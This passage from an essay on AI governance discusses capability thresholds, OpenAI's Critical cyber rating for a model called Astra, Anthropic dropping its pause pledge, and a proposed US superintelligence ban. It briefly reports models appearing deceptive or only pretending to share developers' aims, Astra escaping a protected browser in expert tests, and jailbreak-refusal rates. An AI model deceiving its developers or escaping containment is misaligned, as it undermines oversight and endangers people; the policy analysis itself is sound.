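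Someone therefore has to keep adjusting the threshold. The European Commission can change the EU's figure and can also designate individual models below it. A US Senate bill summarised by Congress Docket would initially set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations but let the energy secretary write a different definition, subject to Congress's approval. Each revision gives companies another chance to lobby for a threshold just above their own models.

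SB 53 also leaves much of the decision to the companies it regulates. A large developer must publish the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and California can fine it for breaking its own framework. But the developer chooses those thresholds, runs the tests, and may change the framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

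OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, when its models were far below the Critical level for cybersecurity. It first treated a model as "High", the level below Critical, in February 2026. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only the goal.

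Before it was certain that Astra met the Critical rating, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and monitored all its agents running on Astra for dangerous actions. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but it might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's previous model and used two flaws that were not publicly known. In separate tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

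OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and began releasing the rest of the model two days later. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

OpenAI's framework is a good example of a trigger changing what a company did, but the consequences were milder than the original version suggested. In 2024 the framework let OpenAI continue developing a model only if its risk was rated High or lower after safeguards, which Karnofsky interpreted as a pause at Critical. By 2026 a Critical model needed stronger safeguards, and OpenAI itself judged that Astra's were sufficient. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, leaving OpenAI's other safeguards to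 stop the rest.

The Critical threshold also did nothing to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, wasn't involved. A rule based only on a model's capabilities can fail to cover a weaker model that is handled carelessly.

### Anthropic drops its pledge

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had made a stronger promise in 2023 to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped this commitment in February 2026.

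The policy had already led Anthropic to activate stricter safeguards in May 2025 against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, including programs that block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic later said the costs had been reasonable.

When it announced its new policy, Anthropic (2026) said that capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

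Anthropic also complained that governments had acted slowly, and said that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. It cited a RAND finding that protecting a model from the world's most capable hackers is "currently not possible". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* adds that the company mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. Karnofsky had suggested an escape clause in case a competitor that had made no such commitment was close to building a better model, though in 2024 he hoped this wasn't imminent.

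Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It sets public goals that it doesn't treat as binding, grades its own progress, and publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances.

Many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's reasons are plausible, but a company could give similar reasons for abandoning almost any promise that had become burdensome. Anthropic kept the commitment while the safeguards were manageable and removed it before reaching a level where it might have had to stop. It did delay its next model that November, but by then no such pledge required it to. A voluntary trigger can bind a company less than its precise wording suggests, because the company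 can rewrite it before it applies. Karnofsky had himself warned that voluntary commitments wouldn't stop companies from racing towards large profits, and that the system would eventually need regulation.

### Milestones that changed little

Sarma and colleagues advise against letting capability milestones trigger policy changes automatically. AI has passed professional exams, reached top scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, and gained users very quickly, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The researchers think it is hard to predict which abilities will matter or what the right response will be, and they expect people to argue about a milestone's importance even after AI reaches it.

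This is weaker evidence against triggers than it seems, because hardly any law required any action when AI passed an exam, so governments that did nothing weren't ignoring a trigger. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* tries to address this problem by imagining a commitment someone might have written in 2020, such as to pause AI development if models appeared deceptive or only pretended to share their developers' aims. The post argues that models have since done these things, or nearly done them, and no pause followed. But anyone who writes such a commitment today can choose warning signs that have already appeared. The commitment might also have been a bad one, if the deception was too minor to justify a pause.

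Sarma and colleagues support triggers that make officials reconsider their plans but don't set the response in advance. Their examples are AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. Outsiders could test the first, but they would need AI companies' help with the second, because only the companies can see how much of their research AI does.

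### Why forecasts return

A trigger determines when a rule applies, but somebody has to be ready to enforce it by then. If a government needs three years to hire inspectors and build secure testing facilities, it must start three years before the first model reaches the trigger, so someone has to estimate when that will be.

The government could use a lesser ability as a warning. Suppose the rule applies when AI has a time horizon of a working month, or 167 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will double nine times in three years, so work on the inspectorate should begin when the horizon is

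167 hours / 2⁹ ≈ 20 minutes

If the horizon doubles every 196 days, it doubles only about 5.6 times in three years, and the government can wait until the horizon reaches three and a half hours. By METR's measurements, the horizon passed 20 minutes before February 2025 but didn't reach three and a half hours until about August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. An official who chooses the warning level is therefore relying on a forecast of how fast the horizon will double.

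In cybersecurity there would have been even less time, because seven months passed between the first model OpenAI treated as High and the first it rated Critical. After a few days of test results, OpenAI decided that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and it told the public the next day. An inspectorate that started hiring on the day of the announcement would have been far too late to inspect Astra.

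Karnofsky expects companies to make forecasts for the same reason. A company might estimate how many years its models will take to reach a tripwire, then hire enough people to have the safeguards ready by then. OpenAI avoided naming a date and, according to *Strengthening cyber resilience*, was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. That is practical for a company that already employs security staff, but a government doing the same might have to pay for a large inspectorate before it had anything to inspect.

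Sarma and colleagues recommend that security policy assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. This avoids choosing a single date, but someone must still decide which timelines are plausible, and AI companies will want to influence that decision. Employment policy also requires a judgment about timelines. Governments can wait for job losses before paying extra benefits, but creating the funds and retraining programmes can take years.

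These forecasts are easier to make and check than forecasts of AGI because they concern one ability over the next few years. Governments can also shorten the preparation by passing the rule in advance and hiring technical experts who would be useful whatever AI does next. If that reduces the remaining work from three years to six months, officials need to forecast only six months ahead, where company insiders' knowledge should also help most.

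### A pause that doesn't wait for a trigger

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose to act now. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the bill they unveiled on 23 September, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval before releasing advanced systems to the public. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

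The pause deals with the lead-time problem by stopping development while the government prepares. But it would also delay the benefits of more advanced AI, whether or not AGI was close. The pause is therefore worthwhile only if dangerous AI is fairly likely to arrive soon or would do enormous damage. Sceptics such as Hattiangadi and colleagues would need another reason to support it, such as the energy it might save.

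The ban on superintelligence is easier to defend without a forecast. If superintelligence is impossible or a century away, a narrow ban would restrict companies very little. A sceptic could accept it for the same reason they could accept an if-then commitment, but only if the definition of superintelligence doesn't cover ordinary products.

The sponsors' definition changed within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September included AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, which would cover AGI and, on a loose reading, some existing systems. The later definition, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, covers AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity. It excludes a system that only equals people, unless the system is dangerous in one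 of those ways.

But the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. AI could set off these capability triggers long before it became superintelligent. If existing models already count as deceptive, the ban could apply to products on sale today. Casar says the bill wouldn't pause all AI, so a regulator would need a much more precise test than "deceive humans".

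Sanders bases part of his case on what company leaders have said. "If the leaders acknowledge they are losing control", he told reporters, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Someone who discounts executives' forecasts can still take this argument seriously. When a carmaker says that its brakes may fail, a regulator can demand proof that they work, whatever the carmaker's motive for saying so. Inspectors can likewise check company leaders' statements about whether they can control their present systems. The leaders' predictions of superintelligence are much harder to check, and the case for a long pause depends more on those predictions.

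Several AI company employees endorsed the bill, apparently against their employers' commercial interest. The Alliance for Secure AI, which also wants Congress to act on superintelligence, did not endorse the ban and called for a "more measured approach." Removing the pause might win over some doubters, but the new department would then have to be ready before companies built what the bill prohibits. Congress would need an estimate of how much time the department had.
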